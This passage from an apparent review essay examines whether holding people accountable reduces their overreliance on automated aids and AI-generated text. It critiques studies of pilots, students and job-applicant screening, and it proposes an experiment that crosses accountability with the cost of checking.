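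All three methods can change the value of a right answer as well as r. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents to a participant who feels fully responsible for it. With p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, a check is worth 1.5 cents to her. The experimenter then announces an interview about any mistakes, and avoiding that embarrassment is worth another 10 cents to her. A check is now worth 3 cents, so she will make a check that costs her 2 cents, even though she would have skipped it before and feels no more responsible now. The effort account therefore also predicts that accountability will reduce errors. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly describe payment for accuracy as a natural parallel to accountability.

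Wilkins' own experiment shows how hard it is to change accountability alone. It measured cooperation rather than overreliance, using a resource-sharing game that forty people played with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The first group shared significantly more resources, but the second group might have shared less because they thought the game didn't matter. The two groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that accountable players took more time.

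### Students and pilots

The best-known test of accountability is a flight simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants in that study showed less automation bias and checked the aid's recommendations more often when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

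Both kinds of accountability gave people a reason to care about the events that the aid was monitoring. A student who had to answer only for tracking the moving target would have had a reason to look at the gauges less, so the result doesn't show that every kind of accountability makes people more careful with an aid. People made fewer errors by checking more, which either a stronger sense of responsibility or higher stakes could explain.

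Two other features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. Wilkins points out that in earlier studies the researcher was an authority figure who was present throughout, which may have increased compliance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick noted that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them. The comparison group may therefore have felt accountable too, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

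*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. This would be expected if accountable students relied less on the aid, because someone who copied it would make twice as many errors at 60 percent reliability as at 80. But if the students were divided evenly, each of the four groups had only 13 people, so a real difference among the accountable students could easily have gone undetected.

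Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Assigning accountability to pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But in an analysis done afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable.

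The correlation among pilots is weak evidence that feeling accountable makes people check. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, without one causing the other. A pilot who has just checked everything may also feel readier to answer for the flight. Only the accountability the researchers assigned could have ruled out these explanations, and it had no clear effect. But the null result doesn't refute the responsibility account. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so their r may already have been close to 1, leaving the experiment little room to raise it.

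### Handing responsibility to the aid

Skitka measured responsibility more directly in the first experiment of her NASA report. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, the more often they followed wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, so the ratings account for about 44 percent of the variation in these errors.

This is a strong relationship for a questionnaire, but its meaning is unclear. Students who agreed may have meant that the aid was to blame for mistakes, which would fit the responsibility account, or only that it monitored the gauges for them, which would fit the effort account just as well. Students who had followed the aid all session might also have agreed because the statement described what they had done.

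The ratings don't rule out authority either. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59. The more often students thought the aid was wrong, the fewer wrong instructions they followed (−0.44). Skitka found the pattern somewhat contradictory, because she took the last result to mean that students who thought the aid was most reliable made the fewest errors. But she had asked how often the aid was wrong, so the negative correlation means the opposite. Read that way, all three results are consistent, since students who thought better of the aid and left more to it made more errors.

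### A second crew member

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a partner would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

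Skitka found no significant difference between students who flew alone and those who flew in pairs. If a student working alone follows 54 percent of wrong instructions, two students who check independently and speak up about any error should follow only 29 percent (0.54 × 0.54). But if each leaves the checking to the other, a pair could do worse than one person. Sharing responsibility may have cancelled the benefit of a second observer, or the co-pilots may have been too busy with arithmetic to check. Giving the second person no work except checking would distinguish between these explanations.

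In the same experiment, Skitka varied the instructions students received about checking. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. A third group also had to verify, and learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

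| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must verify, with an explanation of common errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. Skitka reports that students who learned about common errors did better than both of the other groups, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic (F) of about 3.8, not the reported 12.80, which is close to an intermediate value in the calculation. By those figures, students who learned about common errors clearly did better than the "can verify" group, but their advantage over the "must verify" group could be chance.

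If students had skipped the gauges only because they thought checking was the aid's job, telling them it was theirs should have helped a lot. The "must verify" group followed about half an instruction fewer from the aid than the "can verify" group, with a rough 95 percent interval from 1.4 fewer to 0.4 more. Telling students they must verify may therefore have helped, but most of the overreliance remained. This is consistent with the effort account, because neither that requirement nor the prompt made checking easier or more rewarding.

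### Choosing job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues tested responsibility and the presentation of information in one experiment. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined working in human resources. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that had supposedly used AI to rate them. The dashboard made three mistakes for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title.

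The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three sets of instructions. The control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. The third group read that European data protection law gives applicants the right not to have a decision about them based solely on automated processing. They read that they therefore had to check the ratings, were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, although nobody actually had to justify a decision.

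About half the participants in each group saw one overall score per applicant on the first screen. The others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Clicking on an applicant opened an overview, which led to more detailed pages and to the applicant's answers in a chatbot interview. The table shows how thoroughly people checked and how many of the five suitable applicants they chose. The times are the sums of the published averages for all pages beyond the first screen.

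| | Control | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds beyond the first screen, first job | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds beyond the first screen, second job | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

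People who had read about errors opened significantly more of the detailed pages for the first job, and spent longer on the chatbot interviews for the second. Kupfer and colleagues concluded that the warning made people check more. But the warned group spent no more time beyond the first screen than the control group did, so they may have looked at more pages less carefully. They also chose no more of the suitable applicants than the control group did.

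Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. Earlier research suggests that people perform better when they are held accountable for how they decide than for the outcome, and the instructions had emphasised the decision itself. The control group may also have felt responsible because they were in an experiment.

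Another explanation is that the experiment was too small. With about 30 people per group, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the responsibility and control groups. For the first job, the responsibility group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the control group, with an interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That interval includes an effect as large as the warning's, so the experiment doesn't show that only the warning works.

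It is also unclear how much more responsible the responsibility group felt than the control group. The responsibility group averaged 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the control group, when asked whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under the data protection law. But the control group's instructions hadn't mentioned that law.

The two versions of the first screen made little difference. People who saw a single score spent less time on that screen (106 seconds instead of 181 for the first job), but they checked the other pages about as much and chose equally well. The researchers recommend against such highly condensed displays, but these results don't justify that recommendation. They found no sign that the effect of the instructions depended on the display, though each combination had only about 15 people.

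This experiment varied responsibility but not the effort of checking, although it appears to vary both. The dashboard's mistakes were visible only after a click on the applicant, and the applicants' pages were the same in both versions. The single score only reduced how much people had to read before they started checking. The task was also easy, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. The researchers did not report how often people chose the two overrated applicants, so the overreliance rate is unknown.

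### Checking generated text

More recent experiments have looked at text from generative AI. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments from 2026 with 1,370 participants, who imagined using AI at work. In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained false claims, such as that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The high-accountability group had to check the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The others had to do only a basic check, and no manager would review the posts.

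People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check the AI's output. People with higher complacency scores were more likely to accept the false posts but no more likely to accept the accurate ones. The researchers concluded that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency.

Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but the published analyses appear to use their ratings of how accountable they felt, not their assigned group. This weakens the evidence for that conclusion because, as with the pilots, careful people may both feel accountable and check more. In the first experiment, the two groups' ratings were also close, at 6.07 and 5.63 out of 7. Comparing how often each group accepted the false posts would be a better test, but it still wouldn't separate accountability from effort, because the researchers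 told one group to check thoroughly and the other that a basic check was enough.

The third experiment is relevant to the authority account. Feeling less accountable predicted more complacency, but it did not predict what Le and Kunz call overreliance, which is deferring to an AI because one believes it has superior expertise. If their questionnaires measure these things well, feeling less accountable is different from overestimating the AI.

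In their fourth experiment, Le and Kunz varied accountability together with the complexity of the task and the participant's workload. Participants decided whether to send an AI-written refund report that omitted a customer's missing charger. Some read a long version of the refund procedure and others a short one. Some also read that they had several urgent tasks waiting. The table shows how strongly feeling less accountable predicted complacency in each case.

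| Refund procedure | Workload | Effect of lower felt accountability on complacency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Low | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.30) |
| Simple | High | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.23) |
| Complex | Low | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.33) |
| Complex | High | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.59) |

Accountability mattered most when the procedure was complex and the workload was high. The cost-benefit framework can explain this if checking took so little effort in the other cases that nearly everyone did it anyway. But participants only imagined the workload, and a longer procedure doesn't make it harder to notice a missing charger. The study also measured complacency with a score, rather than recording whether people sent off the faulty report.

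The last experiment compared accountability for results with accountability for following the correct procedure. Complacent people reported a greater tendency to accept wrong output when they were accountable for the procedure, but not when they were accountable for results. This seems to conflict with Kupfer and colleagues' suggestion that accountability for the process works better. But the weaker link Le and Kunz found between complacency and errors doesn't mean that people accountable for results made fewer errors overall.

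### Crossing accountability with the cost of checking

An experiment that varies both accountability and the effort of checking could distinguish between the accounts better than any of these. Suppose again that p = 0.80, q = 0.95 and a right answer is worth 10 cents. A check is then worth 1.5 cents to someone who feels fully responsible and 0.75 cents to someone who feels half responsible. If checking takes no effort, both will check. If the effort is equivalent to 1 cent, only the fully responsible person will. If it is equivalent to 3 cents, neither will. Accountability should therefore affect whether people check only at the middle level of effort.

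The table shows the overreliance that each account predicts if checks miss 5 percent of errors. The effort column assumes that people feel fully responsible whether or not the experimenter makes them accountable. The responsibility column assumes that they feel only half responsible unless they are made accountable. In the third column, people think the AI is right 90 percent of the time, so a check is worth only 0.5 cents even to someone who feels fully responsible. In the last column, people judge the AI's accuracy correctly but still follow its advice in one in five of the cases where they detect an error.

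| Cost of a check | Accountable? | Effort | Responsibility | Authority: inflated belief | Authority: discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 5% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 0 | Yes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 1 cent | No | 5% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 1 cent | Yes | 5% | 5% | 100% | 24% |
| 3 cents | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 cents | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the responsibility account predicts a difference between accountable and unaccountable people, and only when a check costs 1 cent. If accountability reduced overreliance even when checking took no effort, it would have to change how people use evidence they already have. For example, someone who expects to defend a decision may be less willing to discount a gauge reading.

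Real results would be less clear-cut, because people differ in how much they dislike checking. An experimenter should first run a pilot study to find a check that about half the participants make, and use it as the middle level of effort. The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose accountability lowers overreliance from 60 to 45 percent at the middle level of effort and from 10 to 8 percent when checking is nearly effortless. If each person judges one wrong answer, the experiment would need about 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the two effects differ.

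If accountability raises the stakes, the effort account can still lead to the same predictions as those in the responsibility column. To limit this overlap, the experimenter could pay everyone the same bonus and tell all participants that they will discuss their answers with the same interviewer. The only difference would be whether the record names the participant alone as the decision maker, or the participant and the AI jointly.

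It would also help to give some participants the same problems without an AI and make half of them accountable. If accountability only raises the stakes, it should make that half more careful too. If it works by giving people back responsibility they had handed to the AI, it should make little difference to people who had no AI.
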